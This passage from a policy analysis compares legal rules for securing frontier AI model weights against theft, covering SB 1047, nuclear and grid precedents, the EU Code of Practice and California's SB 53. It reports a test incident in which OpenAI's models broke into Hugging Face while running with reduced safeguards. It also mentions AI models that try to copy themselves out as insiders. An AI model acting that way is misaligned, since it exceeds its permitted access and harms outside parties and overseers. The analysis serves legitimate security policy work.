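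One reply is that the first months are the most dangerous. AISI describes the gap as preparation time, in which defenders can use the best closed models to find and repair flaws before attackers get similar tools. If someone steals the weights on the first day, defenders lose that time. Even a model behind the frontier can do damage when defenders are slow. Epoch AI reports that the open-weight GLM-5.3 turned published Firefox fixes into working attacks, for roughly $1,000 each, before users had received the update.

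A gap of a few months can also mean a large difference in ability. NIST found that in a simulated 32-step attack, the open-weight Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached 28.5. Progress is uneven, and Epoch AI put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend in hacking, so stealing it could have given an attacker far more than the usual head start.

The published gaps also compare open models only with publicly available closed models. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, and Anthropic's unreleased successors to Mythos 5 show that such models exist. How far ahead they are is unknown. For a state that wants to catch up in AI research, the relevant gap is probably between open models and these private ones.

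The sceptical argument also spreads the cost of security over too short a period. A secure data centre protects one model after another for years, and a developer that stays ahead always has something there worth stealing. Security also helps preserve the lead whose shortness sceptics cite as a reason to spend less on it. If thieves could take and publish each new model on its first day, the lead would disappear.

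The sceptics are right that expensive protection against copying an older closed model achieves very little once several open models match it in every dangerous capability. Modest defences are also more useful when a model's lead over open models is short. A cap on outgoing data that delays a thief by four months may be enough if the model will be obsolete in three, but would only postpone the harm if the lead were two years. The case for strong security still holds for new and unreleased models, and it is strongest where a test shows a sudden jump in ability.

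### The cost to research speed

Security also reduces the lead it protects. If new controls slow a developer's research by 10 per cent, after a year it is about five weeks behind where it would have been. A 25 per cent slowdown puts it three months behind, which equals Raschka's entire gap. Open-weight developers in countries without such a duty would not slow down.

Nobody has published a good measurement of the real slowdown. The nearest figure is for a delay over safety in general. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Delays the Training of Its Latest AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (2026) reports a delay of at least six weeks, or nearly half of a 93-day lead. Anthropic's decision to accept it suggests that a company can bear a pause of this length at least once, but it doesn't show that a company could bear a permanent slowdown of every experiment, which RAND expected at SL4.

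A theft can erase far more of a developer's lead than a slowdown does, because a rival with the weights catches up at once. Suppose a control delays a developer by five weeks a year and a theft would erase a six-month lead. The control saves as much time as it takes only if it cuts the yearly chance of theft by about 19 percentage points. Few single controls are likely to do that, so the case for accepting the delay rests mostly on preventing harm to people outside the company.

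Where a rule causes delay matters as much as how much delay it causes. Tight limits on a server that only answers customers barely affect researchers, but a ban on direct access to the weights affects their daily work. Exempting superseded models helps because researchers can then study last year's weights with ordinary tools, while the newest weights remain accessible only through narrow interfaces.

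## Ways to write the rule: outcomes, lists of controls, or standards set by an agency

Once a legislature has decided which models to protect, and from whom, it must write a rule that a court or regulator can apply. The law can require reasonable protection and leave a court to judge later whether the developer provided it. It can specify the kind of attacker the developer must be able to stop, or list the controls the developer must install. It can also direct an agency to write the standard and update it. Laws often mix these forms, but each handles the same theft differently.

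An engineer at an AI developer has approved access to a frontier model's weights. Someone bribes the engineer, who copies the weights out of a research cluster in small pieces over three months. The developer had checked the engineer's background, required a second person to approve the access, and logged all outgoing data. But its hardware did not limit how much data could leave, and nobody followed up on an alert in the second month.

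### Reasonable protection, judged afterwards

The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (SB 1047, 2024) would have covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP at a cost above $100 million. Before training one, a developer would have had to adopt "reasonable" administrative, technical and physical protections, "appropriate in light of the risks associated with the covered model". Those risks expressly included "advanced persistent threats", meaning skilled, well-funded attackers who combine methods such as hacking, deception and physical intrusion to get into an organisation and stay there. The EU's duty of "adequate" protection has the same basic form. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024 amid industry opposition, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *California Enacts Major AI Safety Legislation for Frontier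 AI Developers* (2025).

American courts often explain reasonable care with a formula from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), an opinion by Judge Learned Hand. Under the formula, a company should take a precaution if it costs less than the loss it would prevent multiplied by the probability of that loss. The result depends on whose losses count, because a hardware cap may cost more than the company's own expected loss but much less than the expected loss that includes harm to other people.

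SB 1047 would have taken harm to other people into account, because it required protections to fit the model's risks. In principle, it would therefore have required as much security as the public needs, and unlike a list of controls, the requirement would have risen automatically as models became more dangerous or thieves more skilled.

Nobody knows the real probabilities, so a court would probably look at what similar companies do. That would help the developer in the example, because hardware caps are not yet common practice, but following common practice is not a complete defence. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Hand held tugboat owners responsible for lacking working radios, although carrying them was not yet the general custom. But a judge would need a lot of confidence to say the same about an experimental control in an AI data centre. Hindsight would work against the developer, because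 the ignored alert would look damning after the theft, even if the security team had correctly dismissed hundreds like it.

SB 1047 reduced this uncertainty by also requiring each developer to write and follow a safety and security protocol specific enough for an outsider to check. If a developer promised in its protocol to investigate every alert within a day, the state could prove a violation without arguing about what was reasonable. A developer might respond by promising less, although the bill required a protocol good enough to satisfy a separate duty of reasonable care.

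### A named attacker

US nuclear regulation describes the attacker instead. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses reactors, defines a "design basis threat", the attack that a plant's own defences must be able to defeat. The public version describes a well-trained armed group that is willing to kill and die. The group may attack from several directions, use vehicle bombs, hack the plant's computers and have help from an employee. The NRC gives plants the details, such as the number of attackers, in restricted documents to keep them from potential attackers.

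The NRC also tests the defences with mock attacks at each plant at least once every three years. A trained team tries to reach the equipment that keeps the reactor core from melting, and the plant's guards try to stop them. Plants know the dates in advance, which makes the tests easier to pass. Even so, in an earlier version of the programme in the 1990s, mock attackers exposed significant weaknesses at nearly half of the plants. All of the plants had approved security plans, so a regulator who only read the plans would have missed those weaknesses.

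A law on model weights could copy this arrangement, using RAND's grades to describe the attacker and trial break-ins to test the defenses. If the law required developers to stop attackers up to OC3, the grade that covers crime syndicates and insiders, and a crime syndicate had paid the engineer, the theft would be strong evidence that the developer broke the law. A thorough background check would not excuse the developer, because the law would require it to stop the attacker by whatever means work.

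No defence works every time, so the law also has to specify how reliable the protection must be. Suppose it requires developers to stop 90 per cent of OC3 attempts. A developer that exactly meets this standard and faces five independent attempts in a year has a 41 per cent chance (1 − 0.9⁵) of losing its weights. Treating every theft as a violation would punish some developers that had complied, while others with much worse security would escape penalties because nobody had attacked them. It is fairer to base penalties on regular tests.

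Bribery is hard to test. The regulator can give a tester an engineer's access and see whether the tester can copy a decoy file as large as the weights. This checks the approvals, the monitoring and any cap on outgoing data, but it doesn't show how many employees would accept a bribe, so the safest assumption is that one of them will.

Companies can also lobby over which attacker the rule requires them to defend against. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in 2006 on how the NRC had revised its design basis threat after the attacks of September 2001. It found that NRC staff had changed some proposals, including ones about weapons, after the nuclear industry objected. GAO warned that this made it look as if the NRC had based the threat on what industry thought it could defend against rather than on what terrorists could do. AI developers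 would have the same incentive to argue for a weaker attacker.

Nuclear law leaves some attackers to the government, because defending the country from other states is the job of the armed forces. In the 1960s, opponents of a planned reactor at Turkey Point in Florida argued that its design should protect against an attack from Cuba. The NRC's predecessor responded in 1967 with a rule, still in force, that owners need not design reactors to withstand attacks by an "enemy of the United States".

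That division of labour suits model weights poorly. A military attack on a reactor would be an act of war, and the threat of retaliation helps to deter it. But a foreign intelligence service would steal weights secretly in peacetime, and the military does not guard the developer's servers. A law on weights that excluded foreign states would leave out the thieves that many of its supporters worry about most, and no one else would have taken over the defence against them.

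### A list of controls

The North American power grid has had mandatory cybersecurity standards since 2008, when the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approved the first set. A non-profit called NERC drafts the standards, the industry votes on them, and FERC then decides whether to approve them. FERC can return a standard or order NERC to address a gap, but it cannot write the text itself.

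Many of the requirements are concrete. Companies must check the criminal records of people with access to important systems and repeat the check at least every seven years. They must cut off a dismissed employee's access within 24 hours. They must also review new security updates for their software at least every 35 days and, within another 35 days, either install the relevant ones or write a plan to reduce the risk another way.

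Under a list like this, the developer in the example may have done nothing wrong, because a criminal record check can't reveal that an employee will later be offered a bribe. If the list had required a hardware cap, the violation would have been obvious, and a regulator could have penalised it long before the theft. NERC used its standards in this way in 2019, when it announced a $10 million penalty for 127 violations at one group of companies without needing to show that an attacker had exploited any of them.

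The evidence on what the grid standards have achieved is mixed. The early versions let each company use its own method to decide which of its facilities were critical, and most of the requirements applied only to those. In a letter to the industry in April 2009, NERC's chief security officer reported that only 29 per cent of companies that owned or operated power stations had identified even one critical asset. Some probably had none, but the officer asked companies to look again. NERC later replaced this self-assessment with fixed criteria, such as the capacity of a power station. A list for AI developers would have the same weakness if each company could decide which of its models the list covered.

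In 2011 GAO also reported that utilities were focusing on compliance with the rules instead of on comprehensive security. This is the usual complaint about checklists, that staff who could be looking for intruders spend their time collecting proof that they reviewed each update on schedule. Public records of violations do not show how many intrusions the standards prevented, so it is hard to tell whether the paperwork was worth the effort.

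Lists of controls also become outdated. FERC approved the fixed criteria in November 2013 as part of a revision that became enforceable in July 2016. Attackers can now exploit a new flaw within hours, so a company can comply fully with the two 35-day periods for updates and still be exposed for ten weeks. A statute would probably be slower to change than the grid standards, because a legislature has to vote on every amendment.

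### A standard written by an agency

A legislature can avoid voting on each technical change by having an agency set the standards. A U.S. Senate bill, the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (S. 5616), would have done this. Senator Mitt Romney and four colleagues introduced it on 19 December 2024, and it lapsed when that Congress ended about two weeks later.

The bill would have required CISA, the US civilian cybersecurity agency, to "develop or identify" standards for safeguarding model weights and other sensitive information, in coordination with the National Security Agency (NSA), NIST and a new AI safety office in the Commerce Department. Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations would have had to implement the standards and report how they had done so. The new office could have set up ways to verify those reports and fined developers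 up to $1 million for each day of non-compliance.

If CISA's standard had included a hardware cap, the developer in the example would have faced fines of up to $365 million a year for not having one, whether or not anyone had stolen the weights. The cap would have cost much less, an assumed $50 million a year. An agency standard can therefore be as easy to enforce as a list in a statute. The agency can also use secret intelligence about how thieves work when it writes the standard, which Congress cannot do in a public debate.

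However, S. 5616 has several gaps. It gives the Commerce Department one year to issue standards for testing models and for checking the identity of cloud customers, but sets no deadline for CISA's standards for securing weights. It also doesn't require CISA to update them. Because the bill doesn't specify which attackers the standards must protect against, CISA could have chosen anything from SL2 to SL5.

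The bill's scope is also too narrow for security. It covers only models "accessible to users in the United States", so a developer could argue that the bill excludes any model it uses only internally, even its most valuable one. Owners of large data centres would have had to report where their sites were, but not to secure them.

A legislator could fix all of this with a few sentences that set a date for the first standard, require a review every year, specify the minimum grade of attacker the standard must address, and apply it from the start of training. The words "develop or identify" are worth keeping because they would let an agency adopt an outside standard, such as the one RAND is preparing for SL3, instead of writing one from scratch.

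How well delegation works still depends on the agency. A well-staffed agency can respond to a new kind of attack within months, while a neglected one may never finish the first version of the standard. A later administration can also weaken the standard without asking Congress. The statute would limit how much it could be weakened if it set a minimum level of attacker that the standard must protect against.

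### The dispute over detail

Companies that would have to comply usually ask for less detailed rules. *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act's second draft*, an anonymous industry submission on the EU's Code of Practice, called the draft's measures for protecting stored weights overly prescriptive. It asked for "risk-based and outcome-oriented" measures that distinguish between more and less sensitive assets and leave details to existing technical standards where feasible. The grid's 35-day periods show why this objection has merit. A fixed number can be wrong within a few years, and a company that has found a better defence may still have to pay for the required one.

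But the existing standards leave much of the choice to the company. The submission lists ISO 27001, an international standard under which an organisation selects controls based on its own risk assessment, and NIST's SP 800-53, which has blanks for each organisation to fill in. A law that only referred to these standards would let developers decide how strong their protection should be. The submission also opposed six-monthly reports on whether a company was following its measures and whether they were adequate. An outcome-based rule needs more of this evidence than a checklist does, because the regulator has to judge the whole defence. If legislators accepted both requests, the regulator would have to make that judgement without regular evidence or a list of controls to check.

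The main argument for detailed rules is that vague duties are hard to enforce. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a proposal for US federal law, argues that without government standards, examiners have nothing to enforce and courts face more uncertainty about liability. It proposes that NIST, the national laboratories and other agencies publish hazard levels for AI within six months, each with its own required safeguards. The government already does this for nuclear facilities and dangerous pathogens.

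American case law partly supports this argument. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection agency, treats unreasonably weak data security as an unfair business practice. In 2015 an appeals court allowed it to sue the hotel group Wyndham on that basis, after hackers broke into the company's systems three times. In 2018 another appeals court threw out an FTC order that told LabMD, a medical laboratory, to run a "reasonably designed" security programme. The court held the order unenforceable because it did not specify what LabMD had to do. A general duty can therefore support a penalty after a breach, but it is a weak basis for ordering improvements beforehand. Improvements beforehand matter more for weights, because nobody can recall a stolen copy.

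Some engineers may also prefer detailed rules. Tech Policy Press' *What AI Policy Can Learn From Cyber* argues that people who build AI want "clear rules, not endless ambiguity". That is plausible for a security team that needs a budget, because a manager can refuse a request for "adequate" security more easily than a request for a control the law names.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group, takes a middle position. It was responding to an incident described in OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, in which OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face while running with reduced safeguards in an internal test of their hacking ability. *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* (Porcaro, 2026) cites a Reuters report that OpenAI took nearly a week to realise it was responsible.

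Hoffman-Andrews, Noble and Daly (2026) argued in *EFF to Lawmakers* in September that longstanding practices, such as isolating the test environment more strongly and monitoring better, could have prevented the incident or limited the damage. They want new legislation to focus on demonstrated risks of this kind and to close gaps in existing law that let AI companies take unreasonable risks with the public's security. EFF (2026) added in November that developers had discovered most of the recent incidents only long afterwards because they had not monitored their systems properly during tests.

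EFF was writing about models that break out, but its argument also applies to much of the work of protecting weights from theft. Rules based on established practice are easy to justify because companies already know how to follow them and cannot call them impossible. Under such a rule, the developer in the example would be at fault for ignoring the alert. The rule would probably not require the hardware cap, which is still too new to count as established. A rule limited to demonstrated risks would also do little about state thieves, whose successes rarely become public. EFF's approach is therefore a good minimum, but it would not get developers far beyond what careful companies already do.

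Congress has not settled the question. In September 2026, Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler announced a bill on the security of AI agents that would create new standards for companies (Sabin, 2026, *Lawmakers unveil new bill to secure AI agents*). At a House hearing on 2 December, however, members indicated that current law might already provide suitable ways to act against AI-driven cyber threats (White, *US House subcommittee weighs AI policy options amid growing cyber incidents*). The LabMD ruling is a reason to doubt that existing consumer law would be enough to secure weights.

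Legislators could resolve part of the dispute by putting requirements that are unlikely to become outdated in the statute and leaving numbers that will change to an agency. The statute could require a developer to know where every copy of its weights is, prevent any one person from copying them alone, and have someone investigate every serious alert. The agency should set the size of a cap on outgoing data and the deadline for installing updates.

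### Standards that only a state could meet

Detailed wording does not help if nobody can comply. A 2024 forum post, *A Major Flaw in SP1047 re APTs and Sophisticated Threat Actors*, argued that SB 1047 was unfair because no company can keep out a patient and dedicated adversary. According to the post, software always has flaws, people make mistakes, and developers depend on suppliers they do not control. One of these would have been the auditor that the bill required them to hire, and an attacker could use the auditor's emails to get in. The post also argued that security companies whose products failed would be protected by their contracts.

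Commenters replied that the bill required only appropriate protection, so a developer that had provided it would not be liable for a break-in. The bill's wording supports them. The author answered that investigators would almost certainly blame the developer anyway. That worry is reasonable for any duty that a court judges only after a theft, and it is a good argument for telling developers in advance what protection is enough.

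Legislators could also hold developers responsible even when the required security is impossible to achieve. Porcaro would treat advanced AI as ultrahazardous, a category in American law that includes blasting with explosives. People who carry out ultrahazardous activities generally have to pay for the harm they cause, however careful they were. A stricter version would forbid developers to train models they cannot protect. Such a rule is coherent, and OpenAI's own policy has a similar one for its Critical tier. But if the required level were SL5, which no developer has reached, the rule would stop the most advanced development in the country that adopted it. A legislature may want that, but it should decide so openly rather than as a side effect of a security standard.

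Developers would rather share the burden with the government. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) supports a legal duty to protect unreleased weights against hackers and insiders. It also says that the federal government has capabilities no private company can replicate, including classified intelligence and secure computing environments. The second point suits OpenAI because it limits what a regulator could fairly demand of the company, but RAND and Thiergart also concluded that the highest level of protection needs government help.

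The case of the bribed engineer shows how to divide the work between the government and the developer. Only a government is likely to know that the consultant who approached the engineer works for a foreign intelligence service, and only a government can tap the consultant's phone or investigate whether someone is threatening the engineer's relatives abroad. The developer can cap outgoing data, require a second person for every transfer and make sure that someone reads the alerts. Those controls work equally well whether a criminal paid the engineer $50,000 or a state paid $5 million, because the engineer's access is the same.

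A fair rule would therefore require the developer to withstand any single corrupt employee, whoever is paying the bribe. The government would have to share warnings, vet staff and test the defences to help against operations that combine several recruited employees with unknown software flaws and altered hardware. If the law instead copied the nuclear exemption for enemy states, a developer could ignore an alert that could have stopped the theft and still escape responsibility by showing that a foreign government had paid the bribe.

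## The EU duty: Article 55 of the AI Act and the Code of Practice

The European Union combines several of these forms. The AI Act sets a general standard, and a voluntary Code of Practice has each developer name the attackers it will defend against and provides a list of controls to start from.

### What the Act requires

Article 55(1)(d) requires a provider (the Act's word for the developer) to "ensure an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for a general-purpose AI model with systemic risk "and the physical infrastructure of the model". The clause does not mention weights, specify which attackers the protection must withstand, or define "adequate".

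Recital 115 adds some detail. Recitals are the explanatory paragraphs at the start of an EU law, which guide courts in reading it but create no duties of their own. This one extends the protection, where appropriate, to the model's entire lifecycle. It lists dangers including accidental leaks, unauthorised releases, cyberattacks and theft, and suggests securing weights, algorithms, servers and data sets, with physical as well as digital access controls. A developer could therefore hardly argue that the duty excludes an employee's careless upload or the physical security of its servers. But the recital ties the measures to "the relevant circumstances and the risks involved", without specifying which attackers they should be able to stop.

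The duty applies to any company that places such a model on the EU market, including American and Chinese companies. A model qualifies if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes this for models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and the Commission can designate others.

The duty has applied to new models since 2 August 2025. The Commission's enforcement powers began a year later, and providers have until 2 August 2027 to bring older models into compliance. These dates come from the *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from AI. The older models include OpenAI's o3, Claude 4 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which the European Commission's expert drafters of the security chapter gave as examples of the category. The extra time adds little risk from theft, because open-weight models have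 since overtaken all three.

The Act is less clear about models a developer keeps to itself. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and a company might cite this to defend weak protection of an unreleased model. Recital 115 refers to the entire lifecycle, and Recital 97 provides that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant obligations, so both support the opposite reading. The company's argument is strongest for a model it never intends to put on the market. The Code narrows this gap for companies that sign it, because their safety and security frameworks must take into account the models they are developing or using as well as those on the market.

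### The Security Goal

Independent experts appointed by the Commission wrote the Code, and the EU AI Office published the final version on 10 July 2025. Under Commitment 6 of its Safety and Security chapter, a company that signs the Code defines a "Security Goal", which specifies the attackers its defences should stop, and then adopts measures that meet the goal.

The European Commission's text requires the company's security goal to cover outside attackers who do not work for a state, insiders, and any other attackers the company expects based on its models' current and likely future capabilities. The glossary describes the outside attackers as roughly comparable to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on the operation. They have major attack infrastructure but no prior access to the company. Apart from the currency, this is RAND's description of an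 outside attacker at OC3.

The Code defines insiders broadly, covering senior managers, senior researchers, disgruntled employees and planted spies, as well as accidental leaks and AI models that try to copy themselves out. Some companies' policies are narrower. Anthropic's, for example, excludes "sophisticated" insiders, which leaves out a senior researcher with access to the weights. If Anthropic applied the same exclusion in the goal it reports to the AI Office, that goal would fall short of the Code.

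The Code covers states only as "other expected threat actors". A company that sincerely expects no attack by a state can leave them out, and the Code sets no test for what a company should expect. Still, a leading developer would struggle to convince the AI Office that it expects no such attack, because leading developers themselves publicly warn about espionage by foreign intelligence services.

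The Code does not specify how reliable the defence must be. The remaining risk of theft must be "acceptable", but each company sets and must justify its own criteria for that. Two companies defending against the same attackers could therefore accept very different odds of losing their weights. Outsiders may not be able to compare them, because each company gives its full security goal to the AI Office and can remove sensitive security details from any public summary.

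It is also unclear how AI changes the minimum attacker. If the definition means ten people with whatever tools such people now use, the required defence rises as the tools improve. If it means the work that ten people could do unaided, a small group with capable AI models might already exceed that level. The first reading is better because the Code calls for interpretation that keeps it effective as AI develops.

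### The listed measures

An appendix pairs each of 25 objectives with a measure. The table groups the measures and gives the nearest RAND level for each group. The matches are approximate because the Code often omits the numbers that RAND attaches to a control.

| Part of the appendix | Measures | Nearest RAND level |
|---|---|---|
| General security | Strong logins and network controls; email filtering; rules for portable drives; regular software updates | SL1–SL2 |
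| Stored weights | A register of every device and location that holds them; alerts if someone copies them to an unmanaged device | SL2 |
| Stored weights | 256-bit encryption, with keys in a dedicated security chip; decryption only into temporary memory | SL2 |
| Weights in use | Confidential computing "as appropriate" | SL4 |
| Physical access | Entry to data centres only for staff who need it; regular inspections for intruders and planted devices | SL2 |
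| Interfaces | Access only for authorised people and software, checked at least every six months; security reviews of the interfaces | SL2–SL3 |
| Interfaces | Methods such as limits on output; fewer people with unrestricted access | SL3, without RAND's figures |
| Insiders | Background checks on people who could get access to weights; training in how to report threats | SL3, though RAND would check every employee |
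| Insiders | Isolated environments for running models; checks for tampering with training data | No clear equivalent |
| Assurance | Outside reviews; trial break-ins; a bug bounty; a channel for reporting flaws; intrusion detection; a response team | SL2–SL3 |
| Assurance | Periodic integrity tests of staff | SL4 |

A company must meet the Code's objectives but may replace any of the measures. For instance, it could store its encryption keys somewhere other than the dedicated chip the Code specifies. It would still have to prevent unauthorised access to the weights in storage and in transit, and explain to the AI Office how its alternative does so. Companies may also phase in the measures as a model becomes more capable, so an early checkpoint can have lighter protection than the finished model.

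Some entries have conditions. The entry on confidential computing says "as appropriate", which the glossary defines as suitable and necessary for the purpose, so the measure is not optional. The entry on outside reviews is weaker because its objective is independent validation "if internal expertise is inadequate", and the company makes that judgement first. A company with a large security team could conclude that it needs no outside review, although overconfident teams need it most.

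Only one of the appendix's 25 entries deals directly with physical access to the machines, and none covers power, cooling, firmware, hardware suppliers or the radio signals that chips give off. Commitment 6 also covers only the risks of unauthorised release, unauthorised access and theft, so it doesn't apply to an attacker who destroys a transformer outside the fence. Article 55 has no such limit, because it covers the model's physical infrastructure without listing specific risks. A developer that rents its data centre has to obtain even the one physical measure through its contract with the cloud company.

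The appendix also leaves out several controls from RAND's SL3 benchmark, including approval by a second person for access to weights, storage of weights in a few central places, and two independent layers of defence. A company could adopt all 25 measures and still fall well short of that benchmark. The Code is meant to protect against the attackers described in SL3, but most of its measures belong to SL2, with a few from higher levels.

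That mismatch is less serious than it would be if the list were the whole duty, because the measures also have to meet the Security Goal. A company that implements every measure on the list but still could not stop a crime syndicate has not done enough. That failure is hard to prove, however. The AI Office can check a register of copies in an afternoon, but showing that ten professionals could get in takes a trial break-in or a detailed technical argument.

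The goal has to cover corrupt employees such as the bribed engineer. The developer had done the background check but had no hardware cap, so it would need to show that some other control limited how much an insider could copy. It also ignored the alert, which falls short of the entry calling for a timely and effective response to malicious activity. The AI Office could object to both failings without knowing whether a criminal or a government had paid the bribe.

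### How the drafts changed

The experts named a RAND level in two of the drafts and removed it from the final commitment.

| Version | Minimum attackers | RAND level | Status of the listed measures | States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First draft, November 2024 | None named | None | Examples | Not mentioned |
| Second draft, December 2024 | Well-resourced non-state actors, insiders | SL3 "benchmark" | Required | SL4 or above encouraged if the company expects state attacks |
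| Third draft, March 2025 | The same, with AI systems among the insiders | SL3 "security goal" or equivalent | Examples | SL4 required if the company reasonably foresees OC4 attackers |
| Final, July 2025 | Ten professionals with €1 million, insiders | None in the commitment | Required, or an equivalent | Covered if the company expects them |

The European Commission's first draft left companies to match security to their own tiers of risk and included a question for readers about which cybersecurity standards should apply. Readers wanted something more concrete, and the Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* specified the SL3 security level, long lists of controls and numerical targets. One target was that all copies of unreleased weights should have the required protection. The experts said they expected feedback on their choice of SL3.

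The feedback included *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act's second draft*, which objected to prescriptive measures. In the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the experts cited complaints of this kind as their reason for turning the required controls into examples. They also replaced "benchmark" with "security goal". In RAND's scheme, this is a substantive change from specifying which controls to install to specifying which attackers to stop.

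The third draft gave companies more flexibility but made the rule on state attackers stricter. The second draft had only encouraged companies to go beyond SL3 if they expected states to attack. The third required it and specified the grade of attacker that triggered the requirement. The final version has no such trigger and no description of a state attacker. This is the largest loss in the drafting, because it removed the only instructions to companies on dealing with intelligence services.

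In a statement accompanying the final text, the chairs mentioned difficult trade-offs and legal constraints across the whole chapter, without singling out security. One plausible reason for dropping the level is that RAND never meant its benchmarks as a compliance regime, and a European rule that depended on them would be awkward to maintain. The experts kept the substance of OC3 by writing its description into the glossary. They also kept RAND's report as an example of guidance that a company can compare its security against when it reports to the AI Office.

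The final Code also protects less than the drafts did. The second and third drafts covered unreleased research methods, and the third added training data and training code. The final appendix protects the weights but contains little specific to the methods used to develop them. Recital 115 of the Act mentions algorithms and data sets alongside weights, so a developer that left its most valuable methods exposed might follow the Code and still fall short of the Act.

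The trade group CCIA Europe acknowledged that the Code's safety and security measures were more streamlined but called the Code as a whole too prescriptive, according to IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general purpose AI code of practice*. Members of the European Parliament complained that Parliament had not been consulted on significant late changes, while most providers had reportedly received the full text.

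### What following the Code proves

Article 55(2) gives providers three ways to show that they comply. They may rely on a code of practice until a harmonised standard is published, follow such a standard, or show the Commission "alternative adequate means of compliance". The European standards bodies write harmonised standards at the Commission's request.

Article 55(2) grants a presumption of conformity to providers that follow harmonised standards, to the extent that the standards cover the duty. The authorities must then assume that a provider complies unless they can show otherwise. Providers may also "rely on" a code of practice, but signing the Code does not create this presumption, although commentators sometimes write that it does. The EU AI Office's text of the Code states that adherence is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance. The Commission could therefore accept that a company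 follows Commitment 6 and still find its protection inadequate, for instance because the company had neglected its servers' firmware. Article 55 also does not contain the Code's exemption for models weaker than an open one.

In practice the difference is smaller than it sounds. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, judged the Code adequate in August 2025. The Commission said in its July 2025 guidelines that, for signatories, it would focus on whether they follow the Code. A signatory that followed the Code faithfully would have good reason to complain if the Commission fined it over a gap in a document the Commission had approved.

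The Code is voluntary, but the companies negotiated under some pressure. Slaughter and May's *AI Act's new GPAI code out finally* explains that the Commission could have imposed its own "common rules" if no adequate code had been ready by 2 August 2025. Developers that disliked the drafts therefore had to consider that they might like the Commission's rules even less.

### Signatories and everyone else

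By 30 July 2025, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Mistral AI and Anthropic had committed to signing the Code and Meta had refused, according to *General-Purpose AI Code Of Practice*, a web page that follows the drafting. Amazon also signed, while xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, which contains Commitment 6. The Code covers most of the leading American developers, but no major Chinese developer was on the Commission's list in August 2025.

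Because Meta refused to sign the Code, it is not bound by Commitment 6, but it must still comply with Article 55 and show the Commission that its own approach is adequate. In its guidelines, the Commission suggests that such a company compare its measures with those in the Code and explain the differences, and warns that it may receive more requests for information. A company that has not signed could still argue for a different minimum attacker to defend against, whereas signatories have accepted the one in the Code's glossary.

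A harmonised standard would change this. *The EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*, from the American think tank CSIS, notes that the AI Act is a product safety law that relies heavily on such standards. The third draft of the Code, from the European Commission, described the Code as a possible bridge until a standard exists. There was no standard for Article 55 when the final Code came out. The Commission's main request to the standards bodies, made in 2023, concerns high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants. A cybersecurity standard for those systems would not by itself settle how to guard a frontier model's weights.

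Meeting an American standard, such as RAND's planned SL3 standard or NIST's overlays, would not give a developer the presumption of conformity either, though the developer could cite it as evidence of compliance. The presumption can come only from a harmonised European standard or from "common specifications", which the Commission may adopt under Article 41 if the standards bodies fail to deliver. Whoever writes the text will have to decide whether adequate protection includes defence against states. If it covers the whole duty but requires protection only against attackers up to the level of crime syndicates, a developer that meets it will be presumed to comply even if a foreign intelligence service could take its weights.

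## US state laws and the FRONTIER Act: publishing a security plan and following it

California, New York and Illinois require the largest developers to write, publish and follow a document on catastrophic risk in general, which the statutes call a frontier AI framework. It must cover ten topics, one of which is how the developer secures its model weights. The laws do not require that security to be "adequate" or specify which attackers it must withstand.

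A state can prove a violation by showing that a company did not follow its own security plan. It does not have to show that a theft occurred or have an expert testify that the defences were unreasonable. Because the company writes the plan, it decides how much security it legally has to provide.

The case of the bribed engineer shows how much depends on the wording. The developer had no hardware cap on outgoing data and ignored an alert in the second month of the theft. The promises below are invented:

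| What the developer promised in its framework | Did it break the promise? |
|---|---|
| "Industry-leading security" | Hard to prove, because nobody has defined the phrase |
| Background checks and a second person's approval for access | No, it did both |
| An investigation of every serious alert within a day | Yes, from the second month |
| A hardware cap on outgoing data | Yes, from the day the framework took effect, with or without a theft |

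### California's SB 53

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, a year after vetoing SB 1047, which would have required "reasonable" protection. In between, he convened a working group to design a policy for frontier models, according to *SB 53* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the bill. The law took effect in January 2026. AGORA, a database of AI laws, has the full text in its entry *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

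Under SB 53, only a "large frontier developer" has to publish a framework. This is a company that has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold, and that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. A model that uses 500 billion weights per token and trains on 40 trillion tokens passes the computing threshold, at 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations. If its developer had revenue of only $400 million, it would have to publish a short report when the model goes on sale, but no security plan. The legislature wanted to spare smaller companies behind the frontier, but the revenue threshold would also exempt this developer, which is not behind it.

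In its framework, a large developer has to describe its "cybersecurity practices to secure unreleased model weights from unauthorized modification or transfer". This covers both tampering and theft, whether by insiders or outsiders.

SB 53 does not define "unreleased." The word could cover all weights that the developer has not published, including those of every closed model on sale, or only the weights of models not yet on the market. One provision supports the narrower reading, because it requires developers to publish a model's "release date" when they make it available to customers. On that reading, a developer could drop a model's weights from its plan on launch day. Anthropic, for example, could have left out Fable 5's weights as soon as the model went on sale, although the restricted Mythos 5 has the same weights.

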